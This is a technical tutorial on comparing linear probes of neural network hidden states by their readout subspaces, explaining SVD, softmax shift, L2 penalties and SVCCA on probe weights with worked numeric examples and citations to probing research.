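# Comparing linear probes by their readout subspaces with SVCCA

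## Linear probes and the directions they read

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity contains. For example, a probe might predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from numbers a language model computes partway through processing it. Researchers can train a second probe on the same numbers to predict which answer the model will choose. They can then compare the two probes to investigate why a model gives a wrong answer when its internal activity contains the right one. One way to compare them is SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which scores how much two probes rely on the same directions.

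### Hidden states and probes

A transformer, the kind of network used in present-day language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each input, it computes a hidden state at every layer and token position, which is a list of d numbers usually written h. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model's output layer turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary.

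Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to the hidden states of each layer. They compared these probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. The network stays frozen: training adjusts only the probe's own numbers, so the measurement cannot alter what it measures. A probe with c possible answers computes

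z = Wh + b

where W, the probe weight matrix, has c rows and d columns, and b is a list of c constants. The c results in z are the logits, one score per answer. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total.

On ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of such probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. Their explanation is that later layers put information about the image into a form that a linear classifier can use. A layer can only pass on or lose information about the image, but a probe's accuracy depends on the form of the information as well as its presence. Similarly, a raw dump of the bytes in a photograph of a lion contains at least as much information as the photograph, but nobody could spot the lion in it.

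Now take d = 3 and a probe with two answers, yes and no. Let the yes row of W be (1, 0, 1) and the no row (0, 1, 1), with constants 0 for yes and 1 for no. Suppose the hidden state is h = (3, 1, 2). To get a logit, the probe takes the dot product of a row with h, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and then adds the constant:

- yes: 1×3 + 0×1 + 1×2 + 0 = 5
- no: 0×3 + 1×1 + 1×2 + 1 = 4

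Softmax turns 5 and 4 into probabilities of about 73% and 27%, so the probe's answer is yes.

### The readout subspace

Each row of W has as many entries as the hidden state h, so it is a direction in the same three-dimensional space. Moving h along the yes row raises the yes logit, and moving it at right angles to that row does not change that logit. The probe's readout subspace is the set of all linear combinations of the rows of W. Here, the two rows span a plane through the origin.

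The direction (1, 1, −1) is perpendicular to the plane because its dot product with each row is zero. Adding ten times this direction to the hidden state changes every entry, giving (13, 11, −8). The yes logit is still 13 − 8 + 0 = 5, and the no logit is still 11 − 8 + 1 = 4. Adding any other multiple of this direction would also leave both logits unchanged.

*Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) gives the general rule for a network's final layer, and the same algebra applies to a probe. Any hidden state splits into a part inside the span of the rows of W and a part orthogonal to it, which W sends to zero. In the example, (3, 1, 2) is the sum of (7/3, 1/3, 8/3), which lies in the plane and produces both logits, and (2/3, 2/3, −2/3), which contributes nothing. The unread part is often large. One of the paper's image classifiers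 has 192 numbers in its hidden state and 100 classes, so at least 92 dimensions have no effect on the output. Those dimensions may or may not contain anything useful, and the paper makes no claim either way.

Comparing two readout subspaces requires a measure of angle. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths removes the effect of length and gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The yes and no rows have a dot product of 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2 and the angle between them is 60 degrees.

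A subspace can also be described by an orthonormal basis, which is tidier than the rows of W. An orthonormal basis is a set of directions that have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and together reach every point of the subspace. North and east form one on a map. For the plane in the example, one orthonormal basis is (1, 1, 2)/√6 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. Rotating this pair within the plane gives infinitely many others, just as northeast and southeast also form a basis for the map.

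The singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to choose among them. It factors W into three ingredients: orthonormal directions in the space of hidden states, a strength for each direction (its singular value), and the pattern of logits that each direction produces. For the example matrix the SVD gives:

| Direction in the hidden state | Strength | Effect on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2)/√6 | √3, about 1.73 | yes and no rise by the same amount |
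| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 1 | yes rises and no falls by the same amount |

The readout subspace has as many dimensions as there are non-zero strengths, here two. The SVD ranks directions by strength, so a researcher can keep the strongest few and drop the rest.

Strength here means effect on the logits, which can differ from effect on the decision. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and in this example moving along the stronger direction leaves those differences unchanged, so only the weaker direction affects the probabilities and the answer.

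### What accuracy shows

Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on examples held out from training. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a score such as 87.8 can't be called high or low without a baseline. Even random layers can help a classifier. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, passing the images through an untrained network reduced probe error from 8% to 2%. A probe may also memorise its training examples. Belinkov describes a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which researchers shuffle the labels so that a probe can succeed only by memorising, then subtract its accuracy on shuffled labels from its accuracy on real ones. This difference tends to be larger for linear probes than for more flexible ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

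Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. They argue that linear probes usually succeed on transformers because the standard design passes information between its parts through linear maps, such as the output layer they replaced.

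None of these controls shows whether two probes read the same directions. A ground-truth probe predicts the correct answer, while an output probe predicts the answer the model itself gives, right or wrong. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained both kinds on the same hidden states. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the language model Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct option 56.7% of the time, while the ground-truth probe predicted it 76.3% of the time. Across the paper's benchmarks, the output probes were even more accurate, often exceeding 90%. So the hidden states contained a good deal of information about the correct answer and even more about the answer the model was going to give. Like the controls, these accuracies don't show whether the two probes read the same directions.

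Two imaginary networks that answer yes-or-no questions show how much this matters. A probe for such questions needs only one row, and a positive score means yes.

In the split network, the first entry of the hidden state is positive when the correct answer is yes, and the second entry is positive when the model is about to output yes. The ground-truth probe reads the direction (1, 0, 0) and the output probe reads (0, 1, 0). Both probes are always correct, and the cosine between their directions is 0.

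In the biased network, the first entry is again positive when the correct answer is yes, but the model outputs yes whenever that entry is above −0.5. Both probes now read the direction (1, 0, 0), so the cosine between them is 1, and they differ only in the constant b. Both are again right every time.

Both networks make mistakes on questions whose correct answer a probe can decode perfectly, but for different reasons. The biased network computes its answer from the right quantity but puts the cut-off in the wrong place, so moving the cut-off would fix it. The split network represents the correct answer along a direction that its own answer does not depend on, so moving the cut-off would not help. Probe accuracy is 100% in all four cases, so it cannot distinguish the two networks.

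El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, use this distinction to study models that miscount objects in pictures. If the true count is easy to decode but the two probes read different directions, they infer that the model encodes the count but fails to use it in its answer. If the true count is hard to decode, they suspect an earlier failure in how the model represents the picture. They use SVCCA to measure how closely the directions agree, which for probe weights amounts to measuring the principal angles between two subspaces.

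### Decodable information may go unused

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows why a probe's success where the model fails is not enough to conclude that the model had the answer and lost it. The paper's prompts pair several names with tasks, add distracting text and then ask which task belongs to one of the names. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, a probe picked the right task on 73% of the trials that the model got wrong.

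The paper then gives a small counterexample. Let the correct label be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state equal the label. Let the model's logit for answer 0 always be 0, and its logit for answer 1 be the label minus 2, so either −2 or −1. The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the label is 1, and a probe on the hidden state is right on every one of those errors. But the label can also be recovered from the model's logits, since the logit for answer 1 is different for each label. The information is lost only when the model picks the answer with the highest logit.

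Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared two decoders on 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. A decoder on the final hidden state recovered the right task 14.0% of the time, and one on the model's candidate logits did so 18.1% of the time. Their statistical test detected no advantage for the hidden state. They had only 20 training examples per class, so this is weak evidence about where information gets lost. It does show that a gap between a probe and the model's answer is not enough to locate the loss.

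Researchers have to intervene on a direction to learn whether a model uses it. One common test subtracts the hidden state's component along the probe's direction, then continues the model's computation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports such a test on a probe for whether statements are true. Removing the direction flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% when the researchers removed randomly chosen features. The direction therefore affected the model's behaviour, but how much the model depends on the information is harder to judge. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that removing one direction does not remove everything the probe could read, so a new probe trained on the edited hidden states may still find the information elsewhere in them. The paper recommends training this new probe before drawing any conclusion, and erasing a whole subspace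 when removing one direction is not enough.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes another test that works directly on the readout subspace. Researchers replace the part of one input's hidden state that lies in the subspace with the same part from another input. If the model's output shifts accordingly, the subspace contains information that the model uses. The survey recommends using probes to generate hypotheses for such tests, and lists "the model uses P" among the claims that probing alone cannot support.

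Output probes need the same caution. An output probe is a classifier separate from the model's own output layer, which *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares with a probe on questions about cause and effect. Researchers often train output probes at a middle layer, where they find directions that predict an answer the model will produce many layers later. A direction can predict a count without helping to produce it, so El-Shangiti and colleagues call their probe and SVCCA results correlational.

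## Why neither activations nor raw weights settle the comparison

A researcher could compare a ground-truth probe with an output probe using either the hidden states that both probes read or the weights that each probe learned. SVCCA in its original form compares hidden states, and comparing weights entry by entry is even simpler. Neither approach works as it stands, although the case against raw weights is weaker.

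### Both probes read the same hidden states

Suppose a researcher records a model's last-token hidden state at layer 20 for each of 1,000 questions. Stacking these states gives an activation matrix X with 1,000 rows and d columns. The researcher trains both probes on the rows of X, changing only the labels.

A similarity index for activations takes two such matrices and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, where 1 means they are equivalent. Here both matrices are X, so the index returns 1 whatever the labels are. If the researcher replaced the model's answers with coin flips, the second probe would learn something quite different, but X and the score would stay the same. El-Shangiti and colleagues give this as their reason for applying SVCCA to probe weights instead. The labels affect only W, so any difference they make must appear there.

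This argument concerns hidden states as the model produces them. A researcher can also project them onto each probe's readout subspace and compare the two projections, as Park and colleagues do in addition to measuring angles. The projections depend on W, so they do reflect the labels.

The argument also assumes that both probes use the same layer, token position and inputs. The weights are comparable partly because the probes share a layer. Each entry in a row of weights multiplies the corresponding number in the hidden state, so if both probes read the same hidden state, a direction means the same thing in both weight matrices.

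El-Shangiti and colleagues don't always meet this condition. They train probes at every layer and, for each set of labels, use the probe that does best on held-out data. Their ground-truth probes level off at earlier layers, while their output probes peak near the last ones, so the two probes in a pair may come from different layers. An activation index can then fall below 1, but it measures how much the hidden states differ between those two layers and would be the same whatever labels the probes were trained on.

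Weights are also harder to compare when the probes come from different layers. A model might represent a count along one direction at layer 10 and another at layer 20, so two probes for the same label would read different directions. El-Shangiti and colleagues checked for this by plotting their weight scores against the number of layers between the two probes. Scores tended to be lower for more distant pairs, but some nearby pairs also scored low, so depth can't be the whole explanation. Training both probes at both layers would be a more direct test, because it would show how much two probes for the same label differ when only the layer changes.

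A difference in token position causes the same kind of problem. The activation index measures how the positions differ, and the weight comparison mixes that difference with the effect of the labels.

When the inputs differ, comparing activations may not be possible. SVCCA on activations looks for correlations across inputs, so each row of one matrix must come from the same input as the matching row of the other. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) compared nine linguistic tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and judging sentiment, using separate datasets for most of them. The rows were not paired between tasks, so the paper compared the probes' subspaces instead.

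### Different weights can describe the same probe

The simplest way to compare two weight matrices is to flatten each into a vector of c × d numbers and take the cosine between the vectors. This can be misleading because some changes to W preserve the probe's predictions and others preserve its readout subspace.

Adding the same vector a to every row of a softmax probe's weight matrix changes the weights but not the predicted probabilities. Every logit shifts by the dot product of a and the activation h, so the differences between logits stay the same. *A proof of convergence of multi-class logistic regression network* (2019) shows this formally.

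The yes-or-no probe from the previous section has constants 0 for yes and 1 for no, and its rows are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Adding (0, 0, −1) to both rows gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). For the hidden state (3, 1, 2), the yes logit falls from 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 to 3 + 0 = 3, and the no logit falls from 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 to 1 + 1 = 2. The gap between them is still 1, so the probabilities are still about 73% and 27%. But the readout subspace is now a plane tilted by about 55 degrees from the old one, because the probe no longer uses the third entry of the hidden state.

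Comparing subspaces does not by itself solve the problem of the softmax shift. Park and colleagues solve it by centring the weights, or subtracting the average row from each row. In the example, both versions of the probe then have the rows (1/2, −1/2, 0) and (−1/2, 1/2, 0). These span a single line, the only direction that affects the answer. In general, the centred rows of a probe with c classes span at most c − 1 dimensions, so the readout subspace of a probe for four-option questions has at most three dimensions.

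El-Shangiti and colleagues' formula applies the SVD to W without this step. The shared vector adds at most one dimension to the subspace, so it matters less for their nine counts than it would for two classes. But it can still be the strongest direction in the SVD, as in the previous section's example, so a researcher who keeps only the strongest few directions may keep one that has no effect on the answer.

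Rescaling is less of a problem. Multiplying W and the constants b by 10 makes a softmax probe more confident but changes neither its predicted classes nor its subspace. Cosine similarity is also unchanged, though a measure based on the distance between entries would change.

A researcher can also replace each row with a combination of the old rows. If this mixing is invertible, so that the old rows can be recovered from the new ones, the subspace stays the same. But the logits get mixed in the same way, so the answers may change.

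The following two probes show how misleading the raw numbers can be:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes row | (1, 0, 1) | (1, −2, −1) |
| No row | (0, 1, 1) | (−2, 1, −1) |

The rows of A and B span the same plane, since B's yes row is A's yes row minus twice A's no row, and B's no row is A's no row minus twice A's yes row. Neither probe's output changes when an activation moves along (1, 1, −1). The cosine between the weights does not reflect this overlap. The dot product of the two yes rows is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and that of the two no rows is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the cosine is 0 for each of these pairs and for the matrices as a whole.

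### Each type of probe allows different changes

El-Shangiti and colleagues used four types of probe, including these three. A scalar linear probe computes one number, w·h + b, and rounds it to the nearest count. A logistic probe has one row of weights per count and predicts the count with the highest logit. A circular probe has two rows of weights, uses their dot products with h as the coordinates of a point, and predicts the count from the point's angle.

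The fourth type is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a layer of its own between the hidden state and the answer. It computes 512 intermediate numbers, called hidden units, sets the negative ones to zero and scores the counts from the result. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping units 3 and 300, along with the weights that lead out of them, gives the same function but exchanges two rows of the first weight matrix. Two training runs could therefore produce the same 512 units in different orders, and comparing their weights entry by entry would make them look like different probes.

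| Probe | Changes that keep its answers | Effect on the subspace it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar linear | None, apart from changes too small to affect the rounding | – |
| Logistic | Adding one vector to every row | May change |
| Logistic | Multiplying all rows by one positive number | Stays the same |
| Circular | Multiplying both rows by one positive number | Stays the same |
| MLP | Reordering the hidden units | Stays the same |
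| MLP | Doubling the weights and constant leading into a unit and halving those leading out | Stays the same |

Invertible mixing is missing from the table because it generally changes the answers of all these probes. The rows of a logistic probe are not an arbitrary basis, because each row has to score its own class. This limits the usual argument against raw weights, which El-Shangiti and colleagues make, that comparing weight matrices directly is unreliable because two probes can use different but equivalent bases for the same subspace. The argument applies well to an MLP's hidden units, but not to the rows of a logistic probe.

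### A penalty fixes the rows of a softmax probe

Probes A and B are more similar than they appear from their raw weights. Multiplying A's rows by three and adding (−2, −2, −4) to each gives B's rows. If the constants are 0 and 1 in probe A and 0 and 3 in probe B, the two probes always choose the same answer. After centring, A's yes row is (1/2, −1/2, 0) and B's is (3/2, −3/2, 0), so the cosine between them is 1. The raw comparison failed because of the softmax shift, which centring removes.

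An L2 penalty makes this subtraction unnecessary. It adds to the training loss a positive number λ times the sum of the squared entries of W, which discourages large weights. Let m be the average of the rows of W, and consider what happens when we subtract m from every row. The predictions stay the same, so the part of the loss that measures the fit to the labels stays the same too. But the sum of squares falls, because

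sum of |wᵢ − m|² = sum of |wᵢ|² − c|m|²

where wᵢ is the i-th row and c is the number of rows. If m is not zero, the centred matrix has a lower total loss, so the original could not have been the best one. At the optimum, m must be zero, which means that the rows sum to zero.

The penalised loss also has only one optimum. The loss of a softmax probe is convex but may be flat in some directions, such as the softmax shift. The penalty curves upwards in every direction, so adding it leaves a single minimum. Lecture notes on softmax regression from the University of Edinburgh give a two-class example, in which adding a constant vector to the weights of both classes does not change the predictions, and regularisation picks out a unique setting. Researchers often leave the constants b out of the penalty, but this does not affect the readout subspace.

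Without a weight penalty, a trained probe can retain part of its random starting weights. For one training example, the gradient of the loss for row i is (yᵢ − tᵢ)h, where yᵢ is the probability the probe gives to class i, and tᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The yᵢ and the tᵢ each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero across the rows, and plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the rows. If the starting rows shared a common vector, the trained rows still contain it.

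An optimum may not even exist. *A proof of convergence of multi-class logistic regression network* gives conditions under which there is at most one optimum among matrices whose rows sum to zero, but it does not guarantee that there is one. If a probe classifies every training example correctly, scaling up W and b always lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimize it.

A shortage of data can also leave the weights undetermined. In *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach*, Fuetterer, Nalenz and colleagues (2025) note that this happens with gene measurements, which have far more features than samples, unless the model includes a penalty. Probes can face the same problem. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained on 936 images from each synthetic dataset, or 80% of 1,170. If the hidden state has 4,000 numbers, roughly the size in the models that Park and colleagues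 studied, more than 3,000 dimensions are orthogonal to all 936 training examples. Changing W along those dimensions does not affect its fit to the training data. A penalty sets that part of W to zero at the optimum.

Even with a penalty, the unique optimum depends on λ, the training examples and the units of the hidden state. *To tune or not to tune*, a study of L2-penalised logistic regression on small datasets, notes that the method is not invariant to linear transformations of its inputs. If a researcher standardises the hidden states for one probe but not the other, the probes' weight rows may differ for that reason alone.

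Training also has to reach the optimum, and the probes discussed here may not reach it. Park and colleagues keep the version of a probe with the best validation accuracy, which may come well before the loss reaches its minimum. El-Shangiti and colleagues describe an L2 penalty for their scalar linear probe but not for their logistic one. Weights saved before the minimum or trained without a penalty can retain noise from their random starting values. Centring removes only the part of that noise that all the rows share, and a subspace comparison does not remove the rest.

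### Comparing the probes class by class

Once the shift is gone, the rows of two softmax probes over the same classes can be paired by class. In the probes that Park and colleagues trained, one row scores how likely option 2 is to be correct, and the matching row in the other probe scores how likely the model is to choose option 2. The cosine between these rows indicates whether a change in the hidden state that raises one score also raises the other.

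This question is finer than whether the subspaces agree, and its answer can differ by class. A model might use the right directions to count one to four objects but different ones for larger numbers. Nine cosines could show where the directions start to differ, while a single score for the whole subspace would average over the difference.

El-Shangiti and colleagues rely on each row standing for a particular count in another part of their paper. To push a model from a wrong count towards the right one, they add to the hidden state a multiple of the difference between the ground-truth probe's rows for those two counts. The softmax shift cancels in this difference, but if the rows were only an arbitrary basis for a subspace, subtracting one from another would have no particular meaning.

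Some pairs of probes have no matching rows. The hidden units of an MLP have no labels, so there is no natural way to pair them. A part-of-speech probe and a sentiment probe share no classes and usually have different numbers of rows. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also point out that one probe matrix may be a scaled or rotated version of another, or may have a different rank, meaning that its rows span a different number of dimensions. Probes without matching rows cannot be compared class by class, but comparing subspaces works in all of these cases.

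### What comparing subspaces leaves out

A subspace comparison is basis-invariant, meaning it gives the same score whichever set of rows spans the subspace. The score therefore doesn't depend on which row belongs to which answer.

A hypothetical model counts up to nine objects and always answers one too high, except that it answers 1 when there are nine. Its hidden states encode the correct count perfectly. The output probe then has the same training data as the ground-truth probe, but with each label shifted to the next number and 9 changed to 1. With the same penalty, training finds the same nine rows and assigns them to the shifted labels. For example, the row that scores "three" in the ground-truth probe scores "four" in the output probe.

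Both probes have the same readout subspace, so any subspace comparison gives the maximum score. Yet if both probes are accurate, their outputs differ on every picture, and the model is wrong on every picture. The same thing can happen with a circular probe. El-Shangiti and colleagues divide the circle into ten steps, so rotating the two coordinates by 36 degrees adds one to every count and leaves the plane unchanged.

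Class-by-class cosines can reveal the problem. Suppose the c rows of the ground-truth probe have length 1 and are all at the same angle to each other. The rows sum to zero, so the dot product of any row with that sum is also zero. This dot product is 1 for the row with itself plus c − 1 copies of the cosine between two different rows, so the cosine must be −1/(c − 1), which is −1/8 for nine counts. Every matched pair of rows would have this cosine, while the subspace score would be 1.

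Real rows are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If the rows for neighbouring counts such as three and four point in similar directions, which seems plausible, the matched cosines could be high even for a model that is always off by one. Comparing every row of one probe with every row of the other is safer. In this example, the row for three in the ground-truth probe would have a cosine of exactly 1 with the row for four in the output probe, and so on for every count.

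With two classes, the same example becomes a sign flip. The centred rows of a two-class probe are negatives of each other, so a single direction w describes both. If a model always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, the ground-truth probe has direction w, pointing towards "yes is correct", and the output probe has direction −w. The cosine between them is −1, which matches the formula for c = 2. But w and −w lie on the same line, so the subspace score is 1.

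El-Shangiti and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as a sign that the model's final count is aligned with the count information available at that layer. In these examples, the two are aligned only in the sense that the model's answer can be read from the same directions as the correct one. The answer is still wrong because the model turns those directions into an answer incorrectly, as the biased network in the previous section did, and renaming the model's answers would correct it.

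This problem affects low scores less. The cosine between a row of one probe and a row of the other cannot exceed the cosine between the two closest directions in their subspaces. If those directions are nearly orthogonal, every row of one probe is nearly orthogonal to every row of the other, and reordering the classes or changing signs could not align them.

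## How SVCCA works on activations and on probe weights

SVCCA was developed to compare layers of neural networks by their activations. The version for probes applies almost the same calculation to probe weights.

### Layers as subspaces

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compares layers from separately trained networks. Two such networks may represent the same information with different neurons (entries of the hidden state), so neuron 12 in one network may have no counterpart in the other.

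SVCCA starts by describing each neuron by its responses to a fixed set of inputs, which form one column of the activation matrix X. It treats a layer as the subspace spanned by these columns. This subspace lies in a space with one dimension per input, whereas a probe's readout subspace lies in a space with one dimension per neuron.

Suppose two layers have two neurons each, and a researcher records their responses to four pictures:

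| Picture | Layer 1, neuron a | Layer 1, neuron b | Layer 2, neuron p | Layer 2, neuron q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The two layers span the same plane, because p = a + b and q = a − b, and conversely a = (p + q)/2 and b = (p − q)/2. A linear probe could therefore read exactly the same things from either layer. Comparing neurons one by one still suggests that the layers are only partly similar, because every neuron in layer 1 has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every neuron in layer 2.

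### Why SVCCA needs both steps

SVCCA first subtracts each neuron's average response from its activations, then applies the SVD to each activation matrix. It keeps only the strongest directions that together account for 99% of the variance. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), which compares representations within language models, also gives 99% as its example.

Implementations can differ in how they calculate the 99%. In the original paper's appendix, it is a share of the sum of the singular values, but variance is proportional to their squares. If a layer has two directions with singular values 10 and 1, the first accounts for 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so a rule based on variance keeps one direction. The first accounts for only 10/11 of the sum of the singular values, about 91%, so the appendix's rule keeps both.

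The second step is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). For each layer, it finds a linear combination of the kept directions, choosing the two combinations that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair, with each new combination uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until there are as many pairs as directions kept from the smaller layer. The correlations of these pairs are called canonical correlations, and their mean is the SVCCA score. In the example with four pictures, both canonical correlations are 1, so the score is 1.

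CCA ignores how much a layer varies along each direction, so a direction that carries only faint noise counts as much as the main one. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with three subspaces, A, B and C. A has 50 dimensions. B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The other 150 are noise in B, but in C they contain useful information that A lacks. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations whether A is compared with B or with C, even though A captures everything useful in B and only a quarter of what is useful in C.

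If the noise in B is uncorrelated with C, CCA alone gives 50 correlations of 1 and 150 of 0 between B and C, for a mean of 0.25. If the SVD first removes the noise, B has 50 dimensions left and the mean is 1. The SVD only removes weak noise, because it keeps directions that account for a lot of variance. CCA is still needed to match directions across layers, since the SVD only ranks them within each layer.

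Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the directions SVCCA finds are important to a network. They trained two convolutional image classifiers from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After comparing matching layers, they restricted a layer's output to its top SVCCA directions and ran the rest of the network without retraining. The network was nearly as accurate with 25 directions from a 512-neuron layer as with all 512 dimensions. When they kept individual neurons instead, chosen at random or for having the highest activations, they needed far more of them for similar accuracy.

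The useful directions were also spread over many neurons. Even the 100 neurons most closely related to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than the directions themselves. Part of the result is unsurprising for layers near the output, since a ten-class softmax's answer depends on at most nine dimensions of the layer it reads. But the result shows that a layer can have far more neurons than the number of dimensions the network needs.

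### Later criticisms of SVCCA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, developed a different way to separate signal from noise. Instead of a plain mean, their projection-weighted CCA takes a weighted mean of the canonical correlations:

score = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

Here ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation, and the weight αᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of the dot products between the i-th combination and each neuron's response vector. Combinations that account for much of the neurons' activity therefore get larger weights than those that reflect faint noise. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score. Using this method, Morcos and colleagues found that networks that generalise to new data converge to more similar representations than networks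 that memorise their training data.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) raised the more basic objection that CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear mixing of a layer's neurons. They proved that an index with this property cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided the activation matrices have full rank.

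The proof constructs an invertible linear mixing of neurons that turns one layer's activations into the other's. Let X and Y be activation matrices with n rows, at least n columns and rank n. Adding suitable rows makes each matrix square and invertible. Multiplying the inverse of the enlarged X by the enlarged Y gives an invertible matrix A for which XA = Y. An index that ignores invertible mixing must therefore treat X and Y as the same layer, regardless of what their neurons respond to.

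In the example with four pictures, each neuron's four responses add up to zero after centring, so the responses lie in a three-dimensional space. If each layer had a third neuron that was not a combination of the first two, both layers would span that whole space. CCA would then return a perfect score even if one of the layers contained random numbers.

SVCCA partly avoids this problem because the SVD drops some directions. Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is unaffected by invertible mixing only if the mixing does not change which subspace the SVD keeps. In their main test, they trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and different starting weights, then checked how often each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer of another network. SVCCA still identified the right layer only 9.9% of the time, while guessing among nine layers would succeed about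 11% of the time. Projection-weighted CCA scored 11.1%, plain CCA 1.4%, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), the index they proposed, 99.3%.

Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of SVD thresholds, but SVCCA failed their test on image classifiers with all of them. On transformers, all the indexes passed the test, so the failure on image classifiers doesn't show that SVCCA is useless for language models.

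In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used SVCCA to compare language models. They gave pairs of models the same texts and reduced each model's activations to 64 or 128 components. They then fitted CCA on 10,000 training examples and evaluated it on both these and 2,000 test examples. They found consistently high correlations for models that turn a text into a single vector. As a control, they repeated the analysis after shuffling one model's vectors, so that the rows no longer referred to the same texts. CCA picks the combinations that correlate most strongly, so it will find some correlation even in unrelated data, and the shuffled score shows how much to expect.

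### The calculation on probe weights

*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) formalizes the previous section's case against comparing activations by proving that the activation SVCCA score depends only on the representations. The score can equal 1 even when the paper's measure of alignment between the output layers that read those representations equals 0.

*Semantic Convergence* (2025) had already applied SVCCA to the weights of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a hidden state as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. El-Shangiti and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to probe weight matrices. Their method takes two probes with c outputs each, trained on hidden states of d numbers, and has five steps:

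1. Transpose each weight matrix W, so that it has d rows and c columns, and take its SVD, Wᵀ = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are the left singular vectors. They are orthonormal directions in the space of hidden states, ordered by strength.
2. Keep the first k columns of U for each probe. Call the resulting d by k matrices G for the ground-truth probe and O for the output probe.
3. Compute M = GᵀO. This k by k matrix contains the cosine between every direction in G and every direction in O.
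4. Take the singular values of M, written ρ₁ to ρₖ. Each is between 0 and 1.
5. Average them to get the score, (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ)/k.

The entries of M depend on which orthonormal basis describes each subspace, so averaging them would not work. Choosing a different basis for either subspace rotates or reflects M, which changes its entries but not its singular values.

This is almost exactly CCA. Kornblith and colleagues show that the canonical correlations between two centred activation matrices are the singular values of QₓᵀQᵧ, where Qₓ and Qᵧ are orthonormal bases for the column spaces of the two matrices. Steps 3 and 4 perform the same operation on the columns of Wᵀ.

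| | Activation SVCCA | Weight SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | X | Wᵀ |
| Rows, in the role of observations | Inputs | The d entries of the hidden state |
| Columns, in the role of variables | Neurons | The probe's outputs, such as answers |
| Centring | Subtract each neuron's average over the inputs | None |
| Directions kept | Usually enough for 99% of the variance | A fixed number, k |
| Values averaged | Correlations | Cosines |

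The last row follows from the missing centring, because a correlation is the cosine between two vectors after subtracting each vector's mean. For activations, centring removes a neuron's constant level, which contains no information about differences between inputs. For weights, it would subtract the average of the d entries in each direction. That average depends on the choice of axes for the hidden space, so there is no good reason to remove it.

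Centring removes one direction, the one in which all entries are equal. With d = 3, this would leave only two dimensions, and almost any two planes would become identical. With thousands of entries, the effect is usually small, but it is still worth checking whether a standard CCA program centres the data automatically before applying it to Wᵀ. This centring is separate from subtracting the average row of a softmax probe, which averages over the classes instead of the entries.

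The problem with wide layers rarely arises when comparing probe weights, because it would require a probe with as many outputs as the hidden state has entries. A counting probe has nine outputs, while the hidden state has hundreds or thousands of entries.

### Cosines of principal angles

The singular values of M are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) defines these angles one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on. An angle of 0 degrees means the subspaces share a direction, and the number of such angles is the dimension of their overlap.

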